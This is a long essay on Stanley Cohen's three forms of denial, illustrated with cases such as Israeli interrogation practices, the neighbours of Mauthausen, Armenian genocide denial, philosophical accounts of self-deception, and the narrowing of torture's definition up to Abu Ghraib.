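# Literal, interpretive and implicatory denial: Stanley Cohen's three forms and responses to known threats

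## Cohen's question and where the three forms come from

Stanley Cohen (1942–2013) was a South African-born sociologist who spent the later part of his career studying what people do with their knowledge of other people's suffering and how that knowledge affects them. His *States of Denial* (2001) describes how individuals, organizations and whole societies avoid taking in information about massacre, torture and famine, or take it in and carry on as before. Cohen called all of this denial, using the word more broadly than usual. It covers any response, whether deliberate, unconscious or somewhere in between, that stops disturbing information from fully affecting what people think, feel or do.

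Cohen distinguished three forms of denial by what people deny. Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen, is not true, or was unknown to the speaker. In interpretive denial, the speaker accepts that something happened but gives it a different meaning than others do. In implicatory denial, the speaker accepts the facts and their usual meaning but denies or plays down their psychological, political or moral implications.

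Suppose a woman tells her brother that their father has become an alcoholic. "He hardly drinks" is literal denial. "He's a social drinker, not an alcoholic" is interpretive denial. "Yes, he's an alcoholic, but he's a grown man and there's nothing I can do" is implicatory denial. The brother could be right in any of the three cases, even though the word "denial" sounds accusing. Cohen says that literal and implicatory denials are sometimes perfectly justified.

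Cohen built this scheme for past atrocities that witnesses and researchers could document. Some people now want to apply it to a future catastrophe that advanced AI might cause. Whether it applies there depends partly on what Cohen made it for.

### Johannesburg, London, Jerusalem

Cohen traced his question to a winter night in Johannesburg in the mid-1950s, when he was twelve or thirteen. His father was away on business, and the family had hired an old Zulu man as a night watchman. Cohen saw him from the window, bent over a charcoal fire, then got into a very warm bed and began to wonder why the two of them were where they were. The unease lasted. He knew that something was badly wrong and that he could not live with that thought always in mind, and his awareness of it came and went without any decision on his part. Later he puzzled over people from the same neighbourhoods and schools who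 seemed not to see what he saw. The explanations he considered roughly anticipate his typology: perhaps apartheid was invisible to them, or perhaps they saw it and didn't care, or saw nothing wrong with it.

Rock (2014), in *Stanley Cohen 1942–2013*, a memoir for the British Academy, quotes Cohen's oldest friend, the anthropologist Adam Kuper, who recalled that Cohen opposed apartheid but took no active part in politics, because his circle of young Zionists agreed that the situation was terrible and planned to leave for Israel. Cohen went first to England, where he worked as a psychiatric social worker, took a doctorate at the London School of Economics and became well known for *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). The book describes a moral panic as an episode in which newspapers, politicians and experts inflate some group or event into a threat to society. His second famous idea, denial,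 concerns the opposite problem of people reacting too little.

In 1980 Cohen moved with his family to Israel, where he became a professor at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Barbara Hudson, in *Professor Stanley Cohen*, remembers visiting him in 1985 and finding him already troubled by the country's policies towards the Palestinians.

### The torture report and its reception

In 1990, during the Palestinian uprising known as the intifada, Cohen began working with Daphna Golan, research director of the Israeli human rights organization B'Tselem, on allegations that Israeli interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. In 1987, the year the uprising began, a government commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, had found that agents of the General Security Service had lied to the courts for sixteen years about using force to extract confessions. The commission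 condemned the lying but approved "moderate physical pressure" as a method of interrogation, under guidelines that it kept secret.

For *The Interrogation of Palestinians During the Intifada*, Cohen and Golan (1991) obtained usable testimony from 41 of sixty men who had alleged ill-treatment. Nearly all described the same ten methods, including sleep deprivation, hooding, confinement in tiny cells, tying in painful positions for hours or days, and severe beatings. Fifteen of the men had lost consciousness and eleven had needed treatment in outside hospitals. None was suspected of the kind of terrorist activity for which the Landau commission had approved pressure. Lawyers and human rights groups had supplied the names, so the sample could not show how common such treatment was among detainees in general. Cohen and Golan also warned that they could not vouch for every detail, but B'Tselem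 (1994) later pointed to reports by Israeli, Palestinian and international organizations that had confirmed the findings.

Cohen and Golan's decision to use the word "torture" matters for what came later. They had considered writing "force", "abuse" or "ill-treatment" instead, and observed that both using the word and avoiding it made a statement. They tied it to the United Nations definition of 1975.

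Ten years on, Cohen summarized the official and mainstream response as four moves. There was outright denial (it doesn't happen), discrediting (the organization is biased or gullible), renaming (something happens, but it isn't torture) and justification (it was morally right anyway). Cohen and Golan (1992), in a follow-up report under the same title, recorded the reactions while they were fresh, and all four moves are there with names attached:

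- Shlomo Goren, a former Chief Rabbi, held that Jews, and the security service's people in particular, were incapable of doing anything bad.
- Landau himself, in an open letter, called the authors' way of cross-checking testimony "completely worthless" and treated such testimony as part of a routine campaign against the state.
- In the same letter he argued that the international bans concern "severe" pain, and that his commission had forbidden any pressure reaching that level.
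- Dan Margalit, a well-known liberal journalist, wrote that Palestinians in a passing car had apparently harassed his daughter, and that the service could use as much "moderate physical pressure" as the commission allowed in order to find them.

The record of 1992 is messier than the summary of 2001. Flat denial came more from a rabbi than from the state. The Ministry of Justice complained that the report lacked identifying details, and the prime minister, who was directly responsible for the service, never commented in public. Human Rights Watch likewise observed that Israel neither directly denied the practices nor explained how they were compatible with the ban on torture. The army's spokesperson objected that B'Tselem had published before letting the authorities see the text, although Cohen and Golan had sent it to the Attorney General more than a month earlier and received only an acknowledgement.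 The report also drew some real responses. Cohen and Golan thought the press coverage sympathetic and fair, sixteen members of parliament asked the prime minister to confirm or deny the findings, and the government announced three inquiries. The army's inquiry heard sixteen complainants and recommended that the military police pursue eight of the cases. Another inquiry, by the Ministry of Justice and the security service, kept even its members' names secret.

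The reaction closest to what Cohen would call implicatory denial came from Shlomo Gazit, a former head of military intelligence. He did not dispute the claims, and he expected that later readers might be appalled by them. But he argued that B'Tselem was treating the wrong disease, because there would be ugly and unjustified acts as long as Israel ruled a large Arab population. He agreed "in sorrow" with Landau's instructions, assuming that they did not permit beatings. Gazit may well have been right about the underlying cause, but it doesn't follow that little could be done about the interrogators in the meantime, and Cohen wanted to question that inference.

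Cohen was more disturbed by what happened after the argument died down. Liberals were uneasy but not outraged. They soon told him that abuses were part of the situation, that nothing would change before a political settlement, and that they would rather not keep hearing about it. The newspapers had printed drawings of the methods, but before long torture was, in Cohen's phrase, "no longer news". He partly blamed the official vocabulary, telling the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the Landau commission had had "an anesthetizing effect on the public". In April 1995 the detainee Abed al-Samad Harizat died after interrogators shook him violently in central Jerusalem, a few yards from a busy street with cafés. By Cohen's account, the High Court then declined to outlaw shaking, and the next day he overheard two bus passengers casually discussing what the lawyers meant by the word.

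Human rights organizations assume that people would act if they knew about abuses. In Israel nearly everyone did know, from the press or from a relative on reserve duty, so it was not clear that more information would help. Cohen therefore needed an account of denial that included people who knew the facts and did not dispute them.

### From delinquents' excuses to a typology

Part of the account was already available in criminology. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, had asked why juvenile delinquents break rules that they themselves believe in. The usual theory at the time gave delinquents a subculture whose values turned respectable ones upside down. Sykes and Matza thought this didn't fit. Many delinquents feel guilt, admire honest people and draw a sharp line between those they may victimize and those they may not. A boy who really thought theft was right would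 react to arrest with indignation rather than shame. What delinquents learn, on this view, is a set of excuses that suspend the rules for the occasion. There are five, each with a slogan:

1. Denial of responsibility: it was an accident, or the fault of bad parents or bad company ("I didn't mean it").
2. Denial of injury: the damage was mere mischief, the car theft only borrowing ("I didn't really hurt anybody").
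3. Denial of the victim: the person deserved it ("They had it coming to them").
4. Condemnation of the condemners: the police are corrupt and the teachers unfair ("Everybody's picking on me").
5. Appeal to higher loyalties: a friend or the gang came first ("I didn't do it for myself").

Sykes and Matza's boldest claim was that an offender's excuse often comes before the act and makes it possible, whereas people normally think of excuses as coming afterwards. They admitted that the evidence was still scattered.

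The B'Tselem reactions fit this list fairly well. Landau's attack on the report's methods condemns the condemners, and Margalit's column comes close to saying that the victims had it coming. But the list doesn't include "it never happened", because a delinquent explaining himself has already admitted the act. Hamm (2002), reviewing Cohen's book, describes how Cohen extended the list at both ends. He added denial of knowledge at one end, where perpetrators claim not to have known what they or others around them did, and moral indifference at the other, where a perpetrator such as a religious zealot needs no excuse because he recognizes no morality outside his own ideology. Moral indifference brings back, for ideological killers, something like the inverted values that Sykes and Matza had doubted teenage thieves held. Sykes and Matza wrote about offenders' excuses, while Cohen was mainly interested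 in those of bystanders, who have to account for doing nothing.

Cohen applied the theory to governments in a lecture in Melbourne in September 1992, which he published in 1993 as "Human Rights and Crimes of the State: The Culture of Denial". The forms of denial in that article were denial of the past, literal denial and implicatory denial. What he later called interpretive denial appeared there as the middle step in governments' replies to accusations. By 2001 he had made it a form of its own and moved denial of the past to a separate heading.

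Between the two, Cohen used a Ford Foundation grant to study how information about human rights violations reaches the public. He interviewed some fifty staff of human rights and aid organizations and twenty journalists, and published the results as a report in 1995. The people he interviewed send out such information. To illustrate those who receive it, in the preface to *States of Denial* he imagines a couple in New York or Paris who open the newspaper, and appeals from Oxfam and Amnesty, over breakfast. Much of what he says about ordinary bystanders draws on other people's research and his eighteen years in Israel, and he admits that the Israeli case takes up a disproportionate share of the book.

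### Six questions about any denial

*States of Denial* opens by sorting denials with six questions. The three forms answer only one of them, the question of content.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Psychological status | conscious or unconscious |
| Content | literal, interpretive or implicatory |
| Organization | personal, cultural or official |
| Time | historical or contemporary |
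| Agent | victim, perpetrator or observer |
| Place | one's own society or elsewhere |

Calling a statement "literal denial" says very little about the person making it. Cohen lists three possibilities under psychological status: the statement may be true, it may be a lie, or the speaker may be in a state between knowing and not knowing. The third interested him most, even though, strictly speaking, "I didn't know" is a denial only if the speaker did know. He thought political denials were mostly cynical and calculated. The in-between states mattered more for explaining how the ordinary public reacts.

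Denial can be personal, official or cultural, depending on how it is organized. Personal denial occurs within an individual, as when a patient forgets a diagnosis of terminal cancer. Official denial is the policy of a state or another organization able to sustain it. Under Stalinist regimes it could extend to rewriting history, while democracies rely more on spin, selective leaks and renaming. Cultural denial lies between the two. A society, or a smaller group such as a family or a police force, reaches an unwritten agreement about what its members may remember or mention, without anyone giving orders. The Israelis who let the subject of torture drop are an example. The levels influence each other, and a phrase that officials coin for legal purposes can enter everyday conversation.

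For Cohen, the opposite of denial is acknowledgement. People who acknowledge something think, feel and act as the information calls for. They see a problem, are upset or angry about it, and do something, which for most of his readers would mean donating, signing a petition or joining an organization. He was not happy with either term. He wrote that the ambiguities of "denial" were gross, but he never found a better word. It covers a minister who lies, a villager who half knows, and a newspaper reader who knows the facts but does nothing about them.

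"Acknowledgement" is a difficult concept because somebody has to decide which response the information calls for. That seems easy enough for torture in the middle of one's own city, but harder for a mugging on the underground, which Cohen grants it might be quite stupid to try to stop. In the later chapters, as Hamm recounts them, Cohen turns to the few people who seem unable to deny, and finds that the effective ones deliberately choose which problems to take on. So even they leave most of the suffering they know about to others.

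## Literal denial: rejecting the facts

Literal denial, the closest of Cohen's three forms to the dictionary meaning of denial, covers both "it didn't happen" and "I didn't know". These claims need different evidence. Documents and graves can refute "Nobody was killed there", but even a complete archive of the killings can't settle "I didn't know that anybody was being killed there", because that claim is about the speaker's own past state of mind.

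Cohen does not tie either sentence to a particular state of mind. His remarks suggest six possible states, applied here to a resident who says of a nearby camp, "They weren't killing people up there."

| State of mind | Is the sentence true? | What the speaker is doing |
|---|---|---|
| True denial | Yes | Reporting a fact |
| Ignorance | No | Believing it, because the evidence never arrived |
| Lying | No | Knowing better and meaning to deceive |
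| Decision not to look | No | Staying away from evidence in order not to know |
| Self-deception | No | Holding the evidence but somehow dodging the conclusion |
| Cultural not-noticing | No | Taking the signs for granted as part of ordinary life |

### The neighbours of Mauthausen

One of Cohen's opening examples is Mauthausen, a concentration camp on a hill in Upper Austria. About 200,000 prisoners passed through it between August 1938 and May 1945, and half of them died, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Mauthausen*. In the 1980s the American historian Gordon Horwitz interviewed people who had lived nearby for *In the Shadow of Death* (1990). Many told him that they had seen the smoke and heard rumours about the camp's purpose, but had not really known what was going on. They had asked few questions and could not "put together" what they had seen and heard. Horwitz thought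 it was wrong to say that some of them had forgotten, because they had never tried to find out.

Nobody in Mauthausen could have been unaware of the camp. *Where Memory Has Failed*, Heilbrunn's review of Horwitz's book, recounts that in March 1938 the Nazi governor publicly announced that the province would have the special distinction of a concentration camp. The camp was later listed in the telephone directory, and townspeople could watch prisoners march up from the station. The Mauthausen Memorial's *Relations between the concentration camp and society* adds that farmers and civilian quarry workers witnessed crimes there. But a person could know that the camp existed, and that guards beat people in it, without knowing about the gas chamber or the number of dead. Judging the claim "I didn't know" therefore requires knowing what the person means, and the honest answer was probably different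 for a quarry worker and for a shopkeeper in the town.

Some neighbours seem to have sincerely believed a false account of the prisoners. According to the Kirkus review of *In the Shadow of Death*, most of those who testified at trials or spoke to Horwitz described the prisoners as hardened criminals who had died of weakness while doing normal hard labour. The SS encouraged this belief, so a neighbour could have held it innocently. But a neighbour with a bad conscience would also want to have believed it, and it is hard to tell from interviews held forty years later who actually did.

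The clearest evidence of a wish not to see comes from a farmer who lived beside the quarry. She wrote to the police to complain that guards were shooting prisoners there and leaving them to die, and asked that these acts either stop or take place out of sight. Her letter is the opposite of literal denial because it states the facts exactly. But if the authorities had moved these acts out of sight, she could have stopped knowing what happened in the quarry each day. She could then have said honestly that she hadn't seen anything, as a result of her own choice.

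People could also look away simply because they were obeying orders. One resident who had to cross the camp's grounds to reach the centre of town learned to stop and start on command and keep his eyes fixed straight ahead. Heilbrunn reports that the SS sent one Austrian to Dachau for giving prisoners bread, that he was murdered there, and that another Austrian spent eight months in Buchenwald for talking about how the prisoners fared.

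Fear played the same part at Hartheim Castle, a former home for disabled children that the Nazis turned into a killing centre. Drawing on Horwitz, *Bystanders at Hartheim Castle*, by Facing History and Ourselves, reports that neighbours saw buses arrive, then black smoke, and that tufts of hair blew out of the chimney onto the street. Christian Wirth, who ran the centre, called the residents together and told them that his men were burning shoes and other belongings, and that the smell came from equipment for purifying submarine oil. He then warned that anyone who spread rumours about people being burned would be sent to a concentration camp.

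A resident who afterwards kept quiet was not necessarily denying anything, since people can know a fact and say nothing about it. But the threat also gave people a reason not to find out, because they couldn't reveal what they didn't know. Primo Levi, the Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, thought that ordinary Germans had made an effort to stay ignorant. *Holocaust Human Behavior*, by Facing History and Ourselves, quotes his account, in which those who knew didn't talk and those who didn't know didn't ask.

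Cultural not-noticing is harder to find. When the SS opened a branch camp at Melk, some villagers regarded it as nothing out of the ordinary, which is roughly what Cohen means. Many people near Mauthausen did business with the camp, and such trade can make a camp seem ordinary. But the head of a local crematorium, who fought off a rival from Linz for the extra work, had noticed the bodies. For some neighbours, even the more charitable explanations fail. In February 1945 about five hundred Soviet prisoners broke out, and local civilians joined the SS in hunting them down. Anyone who took part and later said he hadn't known was most likely lying.

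Heilbrunn criticizes Horwitz for coming close to blaming the villagers collectively, which erases the difference between the killers and the two families who hid escaped prisoners. Saying that "the village was in denial" has the same fault, because it lumps together people who knew and were afraid, people who believed what the SS told them, and people who took care not to ask.

### A government that denies

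In the Armenian case, the denial comes mainly from a state. By Cohen's figures, nearly one and a quarter million Armenians died between 1915 and 1917 in massacres by the Turkish army or during forced expulsions, though other estimates vary. Survivors, foreign witnesses and official records documented what happened, and outside observers soon accepted the main details. The Ottoman state briefly accepted them too. After its defeat in 1918, its courts-martial sentenced several wartime leaders to death in their absence, partly for the massacres. But later Turkish governments denied any deliberate killing for eighty years, and most other countries, especially Turkey's NATO allies, went along with them.

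A state has no single mind, so the states of mind in the table can only belong to people who speak for it or repeat its claims. A denial that began as a lie can be repeated a century later by people who honestly believe it. An official who organized a massacre in 1915 and then denied that it had happened was lying. A diplomat who repeated the denial in the 1980s may also have been lying, or may have preferred not to open the files. A pupil who learned the official version at school and never heard another repeated it out of ignorance. Some people kept quiet because speaking was dangerous. In 2005 a Turkish court convicted the journalist Hrant Dink, who had written about Armenian identity and the events of 1915, of insulting "Turkishness".

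Turkish denial of the Armenian genocide has also changed in content. Cohen lists four arguments: that nothing of the kind took place, that too much time has passed for anyone to prove it, that the evidence can be read in more than one way, and that the killings were not genocide. Only the first is outright literal denial. The second replaces the claim that nothing happened with the claim that nobody can prove it did. In recent decades Turkish governments have generally accepted that very many Armenians died. In 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, offered condolences to their descendants, while his government continued to reject the word "genocide".

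The dispute over whether the Armenian deaths were genocide is partly about facts. In law, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and whether the Ottoman leadership had that intent is a factual question, with evidence in orders, telegrams and testimony. A speaker can therefore accept the deaths but deny the plan behind them, which is literal denial of the plan though not of the deaths.

### The denial paradox

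Calling a false statement a lie or a mistake raises no puzzle. The trouble comes with the cases between the two, because of Cohen's strict rule that "I didn't know" is a denial only if the speaker did know. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A woman says, sincerely, "I didn't know."
2. To call this a denial is to claim that she is keeping a fact from herself, which is more than being misinformed.
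3. A person can keep from herself only something that she knows.
4. So she knows the fact.
5. But a person who sincerely says that she doesn't know something doesn't know it.
6. So she both knows the fact and doesn't know it.

The strict rule also conflicts with how Cohen uses the word. If "I didn't know" is a denial only when the speaker did know, then an honest and accurate "I didn't know" is not a denial, yet Cohen lists true denials among the possibilities. He uses "denial" both to describe a kind of statement and to accuse the person who makes it.

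Freud avoided the contradiction by dividing the mind into parts. In psychoanalytic theory, denial is an unconscious defence against guilt, anxiety and other disturbing feelings. One part of the mind registers the fact and keeps it from consciousness, so the conscious denial is sincere. In a 1927 essay, Freud described two young men who had each failed to take in the death of a beloved father. He wrote that one current of each man's mental life had not recognized the death, while another took full account of it. This is no more contradictory than one sibling knowing something that another doesn't.

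In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre argued that Freud's theory left self-deception unexplained. Freud held that a part of the mind, the censor, decides which thoughts to keep out of consciousness. To do this, the censor must know the dangerous thought and recognize it as dangerous, while hiding from the rest of the mind that it is hiding anything. A patient who changes the subject just as the analyst gets close to the truth shows how much the censor knows. Sartre concluded that the censor must deceive itself, so the theory explains self-deception only by assuming a part of the mind that already does it.

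Sartre's own account treats the mind as undivided. A person in what he called bad faith is aware, at some level, of what she is doing, so she is not fully sincere. Cohen asks how someone can lie to herself if she would be aware of the lie. Sartre's best answer is that she decides in advance not to ask for much evidence, then lets herself be persuaded by reasons she would otherwise find thin, so she never has to tell herself an outright falsehood.

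The American philosopher Alfred Mele took the idea about evidence and dropped nearly everything else. He rejects the third line of the argument above, that people can keep from themselves only what they know. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) he proposed four conditions that are together enough for somebody to enter self-deception in coming to believe something:

- the belief is false;
- the person treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what he wants or fears;
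- this biased treatment causes the belief in the ordinary way;
- the evidence he has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

Nothing in the list requires him to have first believed the truth or to have intended to fool himself. In one of Mele's examples, a journal rejects an author's article. Hoping that the rejection was unjustified, he reads the comments in that light and concludes that the referees misunderstood two crucial points. If the comments show plainly enough that he is wrong, he has deceived himself, even though he never thought, "My article is bad."

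A resident of Hartheim who accepted Wirth's story about submarine oil fits this pattern. She need never have concluded that the staff were burning patients. She only had to want the story to be true, accept it when she would have dismissed a similar story about a neighbour's barn, and have evidence against it, such as the hair lying in the street. Ruth Andreas-Friedrich, a journalist who belonged to a resistance group in Berlin, described something close to this in her 1944 diary. She wrote of the murders that something fails to click and people do not draw some conclusion. The villagers who could not "put together" what they had seen were perhaps reporting the same thing. A person can, without contradiction, know each of several facts but not what they add up to.

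Critics of Mele reply that he leaves out how precisely people avoid things. Someone who avoids exactly the street, or the question, that would reveal the truth seems to know already what is there. Walter Stier, a German railway official who arranged the special trains to the camps, told the filmmaker Claude Lanzmann that of course he had not known that Treblinka meant extermination. In the same interview, which Facing History and Ourselves reprints, he said of the passengers that it was best not to mention the matter unless you were tired of life. Stier may well have been lying, but even if he wasn't, he still knew enough about the subject to see that it was deadly and stay away from it.

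Mele can answer that suspicion is enough, since people can avoid evidence merely because they fear what it will show. That seems right, and it changes what the accuser has to prove. The accuser must now show that the person had good reason to suspect the truth and handled the evidence as they would never have handled evidence on a matter they didn't care about. This can be checked, at least roughly, by comparing how the same person treats other rumours and warning signs. It is a milder charge than "you knew", which a sincere speaker can deny indefinitely, and it holds only if the evidence did point to the truth.

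### Whether the word convicts in advance

Many people object to the word "denial". The philosopher Edward Skidelsky has argued that the accusation treats the disputed claim as so obvious that only dishonesty or self-deception could explain rejecting it. Anyone who disagrees is then treated as a patient, whose calm arguments are dismissed as rationalization and whose anger is taken as a sign that the accusation is right. Psychoanalysts have long faced the same complaint. In 1937 Freud repeated the gibe that analysis is "heads I win, tails you lose", because the patient's yes confirms the interpretation and his no is dismissed as resistance. He answered that analysts take neither answer at face value and look for indirect confirmation.

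A literal denial can be true. In 1917 British newspapers reported that the Germans had a factory for boiling down the corpses of their own soldiers to make fat. Germany truthfully denied it, and the British foreign secretary accepted the denial in the House of Commons in 1925. People who had heard such stories had some reason to be wary of atrocity reports in the next war. Willem Visser 't Hooft, a Dutch theologian and later the first secretary of the World Council of Churches, at first dismissed reports of the mass murder of Jews as war propaganda. An eyewitness changed his mind, and he concluded that he no longer had any excuse for dismissing them.

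The response of Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the American Supreme Court, is harder to judge. In 1943 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish resistance, told him what he had seen in occupied Poland. Frankfurter said that he could not believe him, but when the Polish ambassador protested, he explained that he was not accusing Karski of lying. This does not quite meet Cohen's definition of literal denial, since Frankfurter never asserted that the report was false. But Karski was an eyewitness and the ambassador vouched for him, and a general memory of wartime propaganda does not seem a good enough reason to disbelieve him.

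Cohen answers the objection by conceding that a denial may be true and the speaker honest. A government can be right that there was no massacre. Investigators can check such claims against the evidence on both sides, although Cohen grants that this is often very difficult for atrocities. He is not always this neutral. He writes that most people assume most official denials of atrocity are lies, unless there is reason to think that the government alone is telling the truth. That assumption may be sound about governments in general, but it cannot establish whether a particular denial is a lie.

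Cohen doesn't dwell on one consequence of this concession, which is that the wording of a denial can't show whether it is defensive, since a true denial can use exactly the same words. Tone doesn't show it either, because innocent people also get angry when accused. Anyone who calls a statement literal denial in the accusing sense has to establish that the fact is so, what evidence the speaker had, and that the speaker handled it differently from other evidence. Forecasts add a further difficulty, because it is unclear whether anyone can "know" one well enough to deny it. Evidence for the fact itself has to come from outside the theory of denial. Horwitz had a camp, records and thousands of dead to start from, and could then ask why the neighbours said what they said. Calling a statement denial doesn't help settle whether the disputed fact is true, because the diagnosis depends on the answer.

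### Denialism

Denialism is narrower than literal denial and usually more organized. The anthropologist Didier Fassin defines denial as the observation that someone is denying reality, and denialism as an ideological position from which people systematically refuse reality. A villager who says "I didn't know" makes one statement about himself, while a denialist campaigns against a fact that the relevant experts regard as settled and tries to make an audience believe the question is still open. Cohen cites the Holocaust denial movement as an example of public, organized denial that is not the work of a state.

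Governments can also deny facts. Thabo Mbeki, president of South Africa from 1999 to 2008, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed treatment with antiretroviral drugs. Researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 300,000 avoidable deaths.

The usual list of denialist tactics comes from arguments about science. Mark Hoofnagle proposed it on his blog in 2007, and Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee developed it in a medical journal two years later. John Cook, who studies misinformation about climate change, turned it into the acronym FLICC and explains its parts on his website, Cranky Uncle:

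- Fake experts: unqualified people appear as authorities, as when a petition against climate science counts anybody with a science degree.
- Logical fallacies: the conclusion doesn't follow, as in "climate has changed naturally in the past, so what's happening now must be natural."
- Impossible expectations: the speaker demands more certainty than the science can give before anyone acts on it.
- Cherry picking: the speaker selects data that fit and ignores the rest, for example by starting a temperature series in an unusually hot year.
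- Conspiracy theories: the experts agree because they are plotting together.

The list has an advantage over talk of denial in general because it describes arguments, which anyone can inspect, and doesn't require deciding whether the speaker is lying or has persuaded himself. For example, an oil company's paid spokesman and a retired engineer who believes him may cherry-pick the same data.

But the tactics are harder to recognize than they appear from the list. To call an expectation impossible or an expert fake, one must already know roughly how strong the evidence is and who is competent to judge it. That is known for climate change, but on a question that experts still dispute, a demand for better data may be reasonable, and "these are fake experts" may be one faction's opinion of another. People who are right can also use bad arguments. Cook's longer list includes attacking a person or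 group instead of addressing their arguments, and calling an opponent a denier without discussing the evidence is an example.

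## Interpretive denial: accepting the facts and changing what they mean

A speaker who can no longer dispute the facts can still dispute what to call them. For example, if interrogators hooded a prisoner, tied him to a low chair and kept him awake for days, a literal denier would say they did not do it. An interpretive denier would admit that they did but deny that such treatment is torture, and would classify it as something else. Cohen sums up the official version of this denial as "what happened is not what you think it is".

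How an event is classified matters because it affects which rules apply and how people feel about it. A general said to have caused "collateral damage" faces different questions from one said to have killed civilians, as does a government said to have carried out a "transfer of populations" rather than a forced expulsion. As with literal denial, the speaker may or may not be sincere. Cohen includes cases ranging from people who can't grasp what the facts mean to others, to officials who cynically rename an act to escape blame or prosecution.

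Cohen uses President Bill Clinton to show how a speaker can fall back from literal to interpretive denial. In January 1998 Clinton told the public that he had not had "sexual relations" with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, and most listeners understood him to mean that nothing sexual had happened. By August there was physical evidence against him. He then admitted to "inappropriate" contact, but maintained that oral sex did not count as sexual relations. He relied on a written definition that lawyers for Paula Jones, who was suing him for sexual harassment, had given him at his deposition, and argued that it left out what Lewinsky had done. A federal judge disagreed and held him in contempt for false and misleading answers. If Clinton's narrow reading was right, his January statement had been true and the public had misunderstood it.

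### "Moderate physical pressure"

A euphemism is the simplest way to reclassify an event, because the speaker only has to keep using the new word until others adopt it, without arguing for it. Hamm recounts Cohen's discussion of what Hannah Arendt called the "language rules" of the Nazis, who "deported" people to "work camps" for "special actions".

The Israeli case is more complicated, because the people who chose the words also wanted to limit the practice. The Landau Commission (1987) recommended that interrogators rely mainly on psychological pressure and trickery, but held that a moderate degree of physical coercion "cannot be avoided" where these failed. Cohen and Golan pointed out that the published part of its report gave no example of a permitted method. They called "moderate physical pressure" a "completely non-pictorial euphemism". A newspaper reader could take the phrase to mean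 a hand on the shoulder or a night in a freezing corridor.

The euphemism "moderate physical pressure" replaced a literal denial. Until 1987, Israeli governments had maintained that interrogators did not use coercion at all, as Imseis (2001) recounts in *"Moderate" Torture On Trial*. Some Israelis who read the commission's full text objected that it dwelt on the interrogators' perjury rather than on torture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Critics Find Lapses in Report on Shin Bet*. JTA's *Israel Rejects Report by Amnesty International* reports that the Justice Ministry later "categorically denied" that the commission had condoned even moderate physical pressure.

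The commission insisted that pressure must never reach the level of torture. It rejected both leaving the security service outside the law and what it called the way of the hypocrites, who claim to uphold the law but ignore violations of it. Cohen and Golan accepted that the commission wanted to prevent excesses, but doubted that pressure could stay "moderate". An interrogator whose first blow fails has a reason to strike again. Effective limits also make the pressure less useful, because a prisoner who knows that it will get no worse has a reason to hold out.

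### Narrowing the definition

Under the United Nations Convention Against Torture, which Israel signed in 1986, torture is the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, by an official or with an official's consent. A government can dispute any part of this definition. Landau disputed the severity, and in 1996 lawyers for the Israeli state disputed the purpose as well.

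In November of that year the security service asked the High Court to lift an order that barred it from using force on a detainee named Hamdan. Its lawyer argued that the intended methods were not torture under the Convention, and that the criminal law's defence of necessity covered them because Hamdan had information that could save lives. The second argument depended on the first, because the Convention allows no exceptional circumstances to justify torture. The judges lifted the order, although they said nobody had told them what the methods were.

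Three days later another detainee, Khader Mubarak, complained to the court about painful shackling, a sack over his head, loud music and lack of sleep. The state offered an innocent explanation for each. It said the shackles protected the interrogators, the sack stopped detainees from recognizing one another, and the music stopped them from talking. It also said Mubarak had not been deprived of sleep, but had only waited for interrogation without a break set aside for sleeping. The judges agreed that painful shackling was forbidden but allowed the rest.

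In September 1999 nine judges of the same court heard these explanations again and compared them with how interrogators used the methods. The sack was supposed to prevent recognition, but it covered the man's whole head for hours, when he could have waited in a cell. Interrogators also twisted his arms behind a low chair that tilted towards the floor, which cuffing him for safety didn't require. The judges accepted that ordinary handcuffing protects interrogators and that a suspect loses sleep during a long interrogation, but they ruled that interrogators could not keep him awake in order to break him. They also prohibited shaking and the "frog crouch", in which a suspect squats on the tips of his toes for five minutes at a time.

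The judges declared that a reasonable investigation is free of torture, but when they ruled on particular methods they avoided that word and wrote of suffering, degradation and lack of legal authority. They left parliament free to pass a law on physical means of interrogation, and interrogators free to plead necessity if prosecuted. Imseis notes that the UN Committee Against Torture had already found that Israel's methods were torture as the Convention defines it.

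On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memorandum interpreting the word "severe" in the American statute against torture. He concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". Mental suffering had to involve harm lasting for months or even years. He took the standard for physical pain partly from laws on health benefits, which mention severe pain in describing a medical emergency. In a second memorandum of the same date, he approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner of the CIA. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's covered face so that he feels he is drowning. Whereas Landau had described the treatment as mild, Bybee defined torture so narrowly that the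 definition excluded a great deal of pain.

### Making Abu Ghraib an isolated incident

In April 2004 the American network CBS broadcast photographs of soldiers tormenting detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Officials could no longer claim that nothing had happened. *The Reality of Torture* (Del Rosso, 2012), a sociological study of forty congressional hearings, shows how the argument moved to how far the abuse extended. An "isolated incident" differs in kind from a pattern, even if the acts are equally cruel, because a pattern points to policy or command.

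At the Senate Armed Services Committee's first hearing, on 7 May, General Richard Myers cited an army investigation that found abuse at only one of the four installations it examined. Senator Edward Kennedy countered with 35 criminal investigations in Iraq and Afghanistan, 25 of them involving deaths. Within days a confidential report by the International Committee of the Red Cross became public. Red Cross delegates had made 29 visits to 14 prisons in Iraq and described harsh treatment that in some cases was "tantamount to torture".

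The generals then tried to fit the Red Cross findings into the single incident. General Keith Alexander told the senators that what the Red Cross had reported and what the photographs showed "are the event", citing a detainee with women's underwear on his head who appeared in both. Senator Mark Dayton replied that the report covered 14 places, and Alexander conceded that he had meant the portion on Abu Ghraib. A week later General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, said instead that much of what the Red Cross called abuse happened when soldiers "fighting for their lives" captured people, and that such captures were bound to be brutal. In July the army's inspector general gave figures that fit this account, with 45 of 94 confirmed or possible cases occurring at the point of capture.

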